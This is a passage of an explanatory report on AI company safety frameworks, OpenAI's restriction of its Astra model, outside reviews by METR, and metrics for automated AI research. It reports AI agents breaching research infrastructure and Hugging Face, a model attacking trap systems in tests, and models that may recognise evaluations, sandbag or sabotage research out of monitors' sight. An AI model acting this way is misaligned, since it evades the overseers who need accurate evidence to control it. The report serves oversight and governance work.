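| AI significantly helps people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its current filters, access controls and security | Individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Extend those protections to more uses and brief policymakers on specific threats | Well-resourced teams won't either |
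| Misaligned AI (AI with unintended goals) could do serious sabotage in a high-stakes setting | Publish its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | The AI won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up research | Log and analyse all critical development work, test alignment, and obtain outside review | Neither outsiders, insiders nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

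At the third threshold, Anthropic mainly plans to describe the risk. It expects to meet the stricter standard in the right-hand column but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic still firmly promises to delay in only one situation, when it has, or is about to have, a model past the fourth threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then delay development and deployment until it could make a strong case that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it lost its lead.

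Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and a model that reaches one is supposed to get stronger security and deployment safeguards. If such a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company would "aim to share relevant information" with the appropriate government authorities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company's framework half marks for information sharing because of vague terms such as "may" and "aim to".

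The three sets of thresholds are difficult to compare. OpenAI has a Critical level for hacking, but Anthropic's table has no row for hacking, so the same skill could cross a threshold at OpenAI and none at Anthropic. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. A company can therefore claim that its safety commitments are similar to its competitors' without outsiders being able to check.

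### The restriction on Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI applied its Critical level for the first time. A model reaches that level for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

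After a few days of internal tests on Astra, a model it had not yet released, OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It announced the decision the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This trigger is cautious, since the restrictions began before anyone had established that the model was dangerous. If OpenAI had waited until it confirmed the rating on 1 September, the old controls would have stayed in place for another 25 days.

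OpenAI moved Astra into isolated environments with limited access to networks and tools, added protection for the weights, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. Lightweight detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams to any likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the inference it covers, which creates some temptation to economise on the safeguard.

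*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the evidence behind the final rating. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

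### Where the computing went

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports how the restriction affected the company's computing for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. In the week after 7 August, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall.

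The three percentages are enough to work out how the total changed. If Astra-class models had an allocation of A and the others had O, then 0.172 × O was about 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so O was about 2.9 times A. Astra-class work therefore started with roughly a quarter of the computing. With the original total set at 100:

| Models | Before | The following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 25.5 | 10.4 |
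| Other | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The total fell by only about 2 percent. Whether this is a problem depends on what the restriction was for. If OpenAI wanted to keep a dangerous model out of insecure environments, giving the spare chips to other models did no harm. But if a government used a similar restriction to slow the development of dangerous capabilities, it would get much less delay than it might expect from the fall of 59.2 percent. Researchers could keep improving their methods on unrestricted models and apply them to the restricted one later, and one of the unrestricted models might cross the threshold next.

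A broader control had a larger effect. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training relied on. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions, and the August fall came on top of this one. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Restricting a type of training leaves researchers with fewer substitutes than restricting one model, though they could still turn to other types of training.

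The August figures cover one week, one company and one kind of training. The baseline was also unusual, because most of the Astra-class computing between 20 July and 6 August had gone to runs that tested safety and security improvements. OpenAI describes the pattern only as consistent with substitution, and says researchers had reported finding other uses for the chips.

OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the tests, judged the results and decided on the response, although it promised to involve government agencies and outside safety organisations in testing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so a model below the threshold had already caused a serious incident. On 18 August the company said it was rewriting the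 framework.

### Outside reviews of a company's judgement

Anthropic's policy requires a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It requires an outside review only if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has passed the threshold.

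Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models as of 15 July, including some used only internally. It raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because the best task-based tests had become too easy.

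METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Because this judgement rests on limited capabilities, it has to be made again for each stronger model.

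Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they did not change any conclusions at its request.

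A second review followed in November, with much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So a company and a well-informed reviewer could disagree about whether the same models had crossed a threshold.

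In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. Some of METR's staff also have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

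The two later reviews suggest that METR would not approve whatever Anthropic wrote. The objection about power still stands, because METR could only publish its disagreement and lacked the protection of a bank supervisor, whom the bank can't dismiss.

### The case for open evidence

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), whose author works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, describes companies' claims as too vague to check. If so, more power to verify them would not help much. No settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and no company has made a set of public safety claims that covers all the important questions. Outside investigators should therefore begin by producing evidence. They would propose hypotheses about the risk, test them in many different ways, and publish as much of the underlying data as possible.

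Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn enough about one another's methods to try them, which they rarely manage in private because of legal and social obstacles. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than company employees do, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

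Commercial secrecy is the main obstacle. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, for example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment of its research. The company's worry about helping competitors may be reasonable. It also complicates the first benefit Cotra describes, because some information that would help a competitor make its models safer might also help it make them more capable.

Pistillo and Stix would keep findings about dangerous capabilities inside government institutes, while Cotra wants evidence about risk to be public. These positions are mostly compatible. An institute should keep a method for breaking into a browser confidential because attackers could use it. Data on how often a company's monitoring misses misbehaviour is more useful to the public, although a published summary may have to leave out the specific gaps.

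### When models recognise tests

Even fully open evidence can mislead if a model can detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The signs might include an unusually tidy task, artificial-looking files, or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave. If the model then behaves better than usual or performs below its ability, the results are little guide to its behaviour outside tests.

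As an invented example, suppose officials think a model has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous. Safe models always pass their test, and dangerous ones fail unless they recognise that they are being tested. If dangerous models recognise the test 10 percent of the time, a pass reduces the probability of danger from 50 percent to 9 percent. If they recognise it 90 percent of the time, a pass reduces the probability only to 47 percent.

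A working attack on a browser proves that the model can build one, whether or not it thought it was being tested, so a high score on a hacking test is still good evidence of capability. A low score is much weaker evidence of inability, so a threshold that depends on such scores will tend to miss dangerous models. The problem probably gets worse as models improve, since the general reasoning that makes a model more capable should also help it recognise tests.

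OpenAI's evidence about Astra's behaviour is hard to interpret. OpenAI built traps that tempted a model to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra in none. The company attributes this to better training, which is reasonable, but a model that recognised the traps would also have scored zero. Cotra has the same doubt about alignment benchmarks, because developers may simply have trained their models to do well on them.

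Anthropic lists undetected evaluation awareness among the limitations of its risk assessment. Evaluators can respond by making tests look more like ordinary work, or by relying more on observations of real use. In March, METR (2026) drew some of its confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 from weeks of public use without a major incident. But that evidence comes only after release, so it doesn't exist for a new model that a company has just started using internally.

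### Safeguards that grow with capability

All of these frameworks trigger safeguards when a single model crosses a threshold. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposes a more gradual system based on Basel III, the international banking rules written after the 2008 financial crisis. Basel III requires banks to hold more capital when their assets are riskier, and regulators can demand additional capital when lending grows unusually fast. Under Mehta's proposal, an AI company would need more testing, tighter isolation, slower deployment or more independent audits as its internal models became riskier.

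Three measures would determine how much it owed. Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a model could do if it were misaligned:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning how many users and other systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A model with a C of 5 × 10²⁶, an A of 0.8 and an R of 0.1 has a score (C × A × R) of 4 × 10²⁵. If the company connects the model to more of its systems and R rises to 0.5, the score rises fivefold to 2 × 10²⁶ without further training.

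The second measure, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, adds up the time experts have spent attacking the model. It multiplies each tester's hours by one factor for independence and another for access. The access factor is 1.0 for full access to the model's weights and 0.2 for ordinary use through an interface. For example, if a company's own team has an independence factor of 0.3 and spends 1,000 hours with full access, it adds 300 to the total. A fully independent team that spends 500 hours with ordinary access adds only 100, but it would add 500 with full access, so companies can raise their total by giving outside testers more access.

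The third measure, the Alignment Robustness Score, also runs from 0 to 1. It records how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows rules and uses tools with restraint when testers put it under pressure or in unfamiliar situations.

A coordinating agency would combine the first measure across the largest companies and track how fast it rose, along with progress on standard tests and any dangerous thresholds crossed. A rapid rise could justify demanding stronger safeguards from everyone, and a slowdown could justify relaxing them. The agency would have to explain its decision publicly but would keep the final say. A dangerous result like Astra's could lead to tighter controls at once.

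Adding up scores across models would help with the problem that the Astra figures showed. When a company moves its chips from a restricted model to other models, their training compute rises, and so does the total score.

### Whether anyone could compute the measures today

The red-team hours come closest. A company could count them now, but Mehta's access weights are placeholders, and someone would have to decide how to score independence. The formula also counts expert hours, but much of this testing is now automated. OpenAI, for example, uses AI models to attack its own safeguards, and an hour of that work has no obvious equivalent in human hours.

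Compute-at-Risk is harder to use. A company knows how many operations it used in training, but "effective" compute usually also includes improvements in algorithms, which companies would need a common way to estimate. A company also can't calculate A or R without knowing how autonomous and widespread its competitors' systems are. Because the scale is relative, each company's A would stay the same if every company made its systems twice as autonomous, and the measure would miss the kind of industry-wide change it is supposed to detect. The agency would have to notice that change through the supplementary tests.

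A company could run any set of tests and call the result an Alignment Robustness Score, but scores would be comparable only if every company ran the same tests. This measure is also the most exposed to evaluation awareness. If a model recognised every test and behaved perfectly in them, it would look very robust, and its developer would face lighter requirements.

Mehta reports no experiments and treats the measures as rough estimates that a pilot would have to calibrate or refute. Mehta also raises the objection that borrowing from banking might make the measures look rigorous without the conditions that make bank rules work. Auditors can check a bank's accounts because the accounts have to balance, but there are no such accounts for capability. A central bank can lend to a failing bank in an emergency, but no institution could do anything similar after a misaligned AI system had spread.

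Companies would also try to game the measures, as banks have. Banks that calculate risk with their own models can report favourable figures, so the latest Basel rules require the result to be at least 72.5 percent of what a standard method gives. Mehta wants standard tables for A and R to serve the same purpose, with outside audits and penalties for false reports.

For the United States, Mehta suggests that reports go to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that proposed the 2024 survey of training runs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would do the technical evaluation. Neither can currently require companies to report AI incidents or punish them if they don't, so the system would start as a voluntary pilot. In the meantime, companies would supply the numbers that determine how much safety work is required of them.

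## Measuring how far AI research is automated

AI research automation is the use of AI to do the work of developing AI. Companies often discuss it as recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help build better systems that then help build the next ones. The main reason to watch it is that it could speed up progress beyond the pace on which the schedules for company safeguards and outside reviews are based. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires a risk report every three to six months. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every 3.6 months, so it roughly triples in half a year. If AI took over enough research to double that pace, the horizon would grow tenfold in that time. Compute thresholds and hacking tests would also give less warning.

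Automation could also outpace human review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an "oversight gap" between the checking that AI research needs and the checking it gets. Agents can produce more code and experiments in a day than anyone can review. If automation leads a company to employ fewer researchers, fewer people can check the work, and those who remain may lose the hands-on knowledge needed to spot mistakes.

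The gap could also narrow. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can watch them continuously, which human staff would not accept. Researchers freed from routine coding could spend the time on review, but they could equally spend it making models more capable. Chan and colleagues worry that safety research will speed up less than other AI research, because it is hard to measure whether a model has become safer, especially if the model hides misbehaviour.

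### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, proposed 14 metrics in March 2026. Many serve more than one purpose, so the table lists each under its main one.

| Purpose | Metric | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of automation | AI's scores on research tasks | Companies, outside testers |
| | Trials comparing people, AI, and teams of both | Companies, outside researchers |
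| | Staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Companies, with surveys designed outside |
| | How researchers spend their time | Companies, with software written outside |
| | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Companies; outsiders can estimate the number |
| | Division of compute among activities | Companies, governments in confidence; outsiders can estimate it |
| | Compute's share of research spending | Companies, governments in confidence |
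| Pace of progress | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Companies, outside researchers |
| Oversight gap | Share of staged sabotage that monitoring catches | Companies |
| | Tests for misaligned behaviour | Companies, outside testers |
| | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Companies, governments in confidence |
| | Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Companies |
| | Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Companies, governments in confidence |
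| | Actions AI may take with or without approval | Companies |

Only one metric mainly measures pace, but several others help measure it. A company could compare how fast AI is improving at safety research and at other research, or check whether AI helps its safety team as much as it helps the team that trains its models.

Companies would have to collect most of the data because so little of it is visible from outside. Outsiders can count researchers on LinkedIn, but they can't see who approved a training run. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments receive the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could also hide the company where AI speeds up research the most. If AI sped up research by 10 percent at four companies and doubled the pace at a fifth company, the average speed-up would be only 28 percent.

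### Pace, time and defects

To measure the pace of software progress, a company could track how much compute it takes to reach a fixed score. Suppose a score that took 8 × 10²⁴ operations last year takes 2 × 10²⁴ this year. Efficiency has then risen fourfold, which is two doublings in one year. If it had previously doubled each year, software would now be improving at twice its old rate.

This calculation doesn't show why efficiency rose. Some improvements work better at larger scale, so a company can gain efficiency just by spending more on training. In one comparison cited by Chan and colleagues, switching from an older model design to the one behind today's chatbots improved efficiency 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶.

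Tracking how researchers spend their time measures the daily work more directly. Software, perhaps with AI's help, would sort what they do on their screens into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, directing agents and reviewing the agents' output. A large shift from doing the work to directing agents would be strong evidence of automation. The same data can be used to measure oversight if the company also tracks how much there is to review. For example, a researcher might go from spending five hours a week checking 1,000 lines of code to spending ten hours checking 8,000. Review time would double, but the time spent on each line would fall from 18 seconds to 4.5. The software would miss thinking away from the screen, and employees may reasonably object to being watched.

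Defect counts can rise when staff review a smaller share of changes in detail. Suppose, again with invented figures, that agents make 1,000 changes to a company's code in a month. Staff review 400 in detail and glance at the other 600. The company later finds defects in 2 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second, or 38 altogether. Six months later the agents make 5,000 changes a month, and staff still have time to review only 400 in detail. The defect rate in each group is the same, so the agents are no more error-prone than before, but the company now has 238 defects. Chan and colleagues would therefore report defects separately for each level of review.

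Even so, the count could understate the danger. A company finds a defect only if someone or something looks for it, so a company that stopped looking would report no new defects.

Attempted sabotage poses the same problem, but here one metric can be used to correct another. If a company's monitoring catches 60 percent of staged attempts and finds 12 real ones in a quarter, the true number is probably closer to 20. This assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as staged ones, which would be false if an AI system were trying to avoid detection.

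### What OpenAI has published

No company publishes all 14 metrics, but the largest have begun to release their own figures. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. It calculated agent-workdays by adding up the time agents spent running and dividing it into eight-hour days. Before June, there had been fewer agent-workdays than human workdays.

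The ratio measures agents' work only by running time. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach counts as much as one that fixes a serious fault in the same time, and an agent that finishes a person's day of work in 30 minutes adds only a sixteenth of a workday. The human side of the ratio covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers.

OpenAI also measured how much each of its researchers used agents. The median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and the one at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These figures are based on the prices outside customers would pay, so they overstate OpenAI's own cost if those prices include a profit. They cover most but not all of the company's agent use. Switching to a more expensive model could raise them even if the agents did no more work.

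Success rates are closer to what a regulator would want to know. OpenAI had an AI classifier read records of agents' work, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, someone had intervened at least once.

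The company left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, which could skew the success rate considerably. For example, if 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 20 failed and 40 were uncertain, the published rate would be 67 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent.

Success rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. As researchers learn what agents are good at, the rate could rise even if the agents don't improve. It could also fall as researchers become more ambitious. OpenAI's researchers, for example, have been delegating longer and higher-level tasks.

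OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Its data fit this, since high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of the agents' output.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its compute. To measure the first, Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI that grades tasks by how much of the work AI does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that in the August result, Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work, and AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent.

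Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person can approve a result without understanding it. The 26 percent figure also doesn't show whether Claude led difficult or routine work.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers produced on average eight times as much code as before coding agents, according to The Decoder. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that the company's Mythos Preview model increased their output fourfold, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

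OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. The share has risen quickly at Google, where Chan and colleagues put it at 50 percent in March. But this measure counts a routine script as heavily as a change to how a model learns, and it doesn't show whether a company's models are improving faster.

A regulator couldn't use the other figures to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, because OpenAI counts the hours that agents run and Anthropic grades tasks by who led them.

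### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the result of this activity directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic for the assessment METR published in November. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

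METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the company's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

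When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Much of the evidence for an acceleration comes from models that the public could not use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when the Mythos model appeared and an unchanged rate of progress otherwise. Anthropic's recent internal models make that reading much harder to defend. An outside monitor without access to such models would have noticed the acceleration later, if at all.

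"Twice as fast" here means twice as many index points a year. That is not necessarily twice as much progress, given Lewis's doubts about the units of such scales. The benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers.

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. On the index estimate, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have brought Anthropic to about 1.7 times its old pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

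A new training method is one such factor. Epoch AI traced the acceleration it found on three measures to reasoning models, which people could have invented without help from AI. But reasoning models first appeared in late 2024, during METR's baseline period. They would have raised the old rate as well as the new one, so they can't easily explain a doubling since October 2025.

Readers can argue about the 1.9, but they have almost no way to check the 80 percent. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, although METR could state that it saw none likely to stop further acceleration.

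METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing. Full publication might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to put it together.

### From more code to faster progress

Eight times as much code and twice the progress could both be accurate. Suppose a research project takes ten days, with four spent writing code, three waiting for experiments and three deciding what to try next. If agents make the coding eight times faster, the project takes six and a half days, and the researcher finishes about 1.5 times as many projects. Even instant coding would raise that only to about 1.7. OpenAI expects this pattern, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more and more of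 researchers' time.

The example keeps the mix of work fixed, but researchers who can get code with less effort may work in new ways. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to Anthropic's eightfold figure. Under all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Kwa's colleagues disagree about the modelling, which assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. The Decoder reports that Claude's code at Anthropic was somewhat worse than human-written code in late 2025.

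The number of experiments run is no more reliable as a sign of progress. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's available compute had also grown significantly, and the count weights trivial and important experiments equally.

Surveying researchers avoids counting lines of code but introduces other errors. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought that AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how badly people judge such things. The reviewers also thought that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before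 automating all of it.

Cotra works backwards from a doubling in the rate of progress to how much faster researchers must be working. A model's capability depends on training compute and on software improvements that get more out of each operation. Suppose the two used to contribute equally and training compute keeps growing as before. Software must then improve three times as fast for overall progress to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If software used to contribute two thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times, partly because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

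Researchers need chips as well as time to find software improvements. If chips and labour matter equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. With the same chips, doubling the pace would take four times the labour, and tripling it would take nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner at a faster pace, so Cotra guesses that AI now makes researchers about ten times as productive. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put the multiple at about 12.

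The agreement is only weakly reassuring, because staff estimates are very unreliable and the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If progress rose with the cube root of labour instead, the range of 4 to 9 would become 8 to 27.

Still, both lines of reasoning suggest that activity grows much faster than progress. A regulator who saw only the eightfold rise in code would greatly overestimate how much progress at Anthropic had sped up. Activity is better evidence of a change in how the work is done, which is a reason to check whether human review has kept up.

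### A number without a limit

In October, Bodkin and colleagues made the most direct criticism of the companies' disclosures. They value the published figures, but point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which they would trigger a limit. Nobody has said what should happen if AI agents do 30 workdays of work for every human workday, or if Claude leads 60 percent of Anthropic's research. Chan and colleagues likewise don't say what reading on the 14 metrics would be too high.

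The criticism does not fully apply to Anthropic, whose current policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. According to Cotra, Anthropic crosses it if overall progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

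The dispute shows how hard this kind of threshold is to apply. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes two. METR's baseline is an average over 19 months, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which may have been higher. But AI was already helping somewhat in 2025, which would have raised that baseline and made the acceleration look smaller.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the confidential version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

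Crossing the threshold would mostly bring more monitoring and review, since Anthropic's only firm promise to delay applies when it is clearly ahead of every competitor. Anthropic can also redefine the threshold, and it lists an updated threshold for automated research among the policy changes since its previous risk report. OpenAI's framework also has levels for AI self-improvement, but these concern what a model can do, and the company has not connected its published usage figures to them. It is therefore still fair to make the narrower criticism that no result on the published measures would commit either company to slow down.

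There may be no good number for how far AI research is automated. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Many doubted that anybody could define an effective red line for it. One said that the more concrete the line, the less it has to do with the runaway acceleration people fear.

Bodkin and colleagues would instead test whether people still understand the work. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a contribution, such as a change to how a model is trained, and questions the people responsible for it. They must explain it without AI's help, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. Together they must know the design thoroughly and the results well, but they don't have to explain model behavior that nobody in the field can explain. If they fail, development of that contribution stops,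 along with any release that depends on it, until they fix the problem. A team that keeps failing loses its permission to release anything.

There is some reason to expect failures. One OpenAI researcher has written that they barely look at raw code any more. Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had risen while reviewers made fewer comments per line. They also cite randomised experiments in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI's help understood it less well and were not significantly faster on average.

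Sampling reduces the work of an audit but limits what auditors can find. If 10 percent of a company's contributions are not understood by anyone, an audit of 20 chosen at random has an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the share is 2 percent, the chance falls to 33 percent, so the method is better at detecting widespread neglect than a rare, serious lapse. Staff could also study for the interview and then go back to approving code they haven't read.

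Unlike a threshold for acceleration, the audit doesn't require an estimate of how fast progress is or how much of it AI caused. But it protects only against the loss of human understanding. A company whose staff understood everything could still advance too quickly for governments to respond.

### Making disclosure compulsory

Anthropic and OpenAI chose what to measure, how to define it and when to publish it, and they could stop at any time. OpenAI says that it and other companies should be required to track their progress towards RSI publicly. When it published its September figures, its chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. A company that already collects such data would find a reporting law easy to obey, so supporting one is not much of a sacrifice, but the law would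 also bind competitors that publish nothing.

Chan and colleagues more cautiously recommend that companies and outside groups start tracking the metrics and that governments build systems for confidential reporting. Officials could then start to learn which metrics are useful before any are written into law. Confidentiality would also keep the most sensitive information, such as AI's role in decisions about training runs, away from competitors, but the public would have to trust officials to respond to the reports.

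Anthropic prefers to bring in outsiders, and has promised to admit evaluators from several organisations to monitor measures such as its own three. A law could make this kind of access compulsory, which would matter most for judgements that no form can capture, such as METR's 80 percent. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress use its existing power to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else the company knows. Legislators would then see the redacted evidence, but only once and from one company.

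Any reporting law would need common definitions. Lorica asks what counts as AI-driven self-improvement, and the companies' current figures show how much the results depend on the definition. If a law required companies to report the share of research that AI leads, a company could lower its figure by having a person approve each step without reading it. Requiring counts of defects and sabotage attempts would create a worse incentive, because a company that looked less carefully would have less to report. A law could reduce this problem by also requiring the results of staged sabotage tests, so that officials could estimate how many real attempts the company had missed.

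## Accounting for how companies use their compute

Chip time is easier to define than the share of research that AI leads. Every experiment, training run and coding agent uses a certain number of chips for a certain number of hours, which a company's own software can record. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it down, proposed basing a monitoring regime on these records. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that frontier AI companies should regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors should verify the reports.

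Lifland sees these disclosures as the first step towards pacing, which means deliberately delaying when developers reach a given level of AI capability. Reporting would not slow a company down by itself, but a company that had agreed to slow down could use the reports to prove to competitors that it was doing so. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explained how companies would produce the figures.

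### From a log to a common unit

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry lists the type of chip, the hours used, the time window and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the entry also links to the code and data, any jobs or AI agents that the job started, and any agent that launched it. An auditor could follow these links from a researcher's request, through several agents, to the experiments those agents ran. For a customer's query, the company records the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange will be used in training. It also keeps the transcript, unless an agreement with the customer rules this out.

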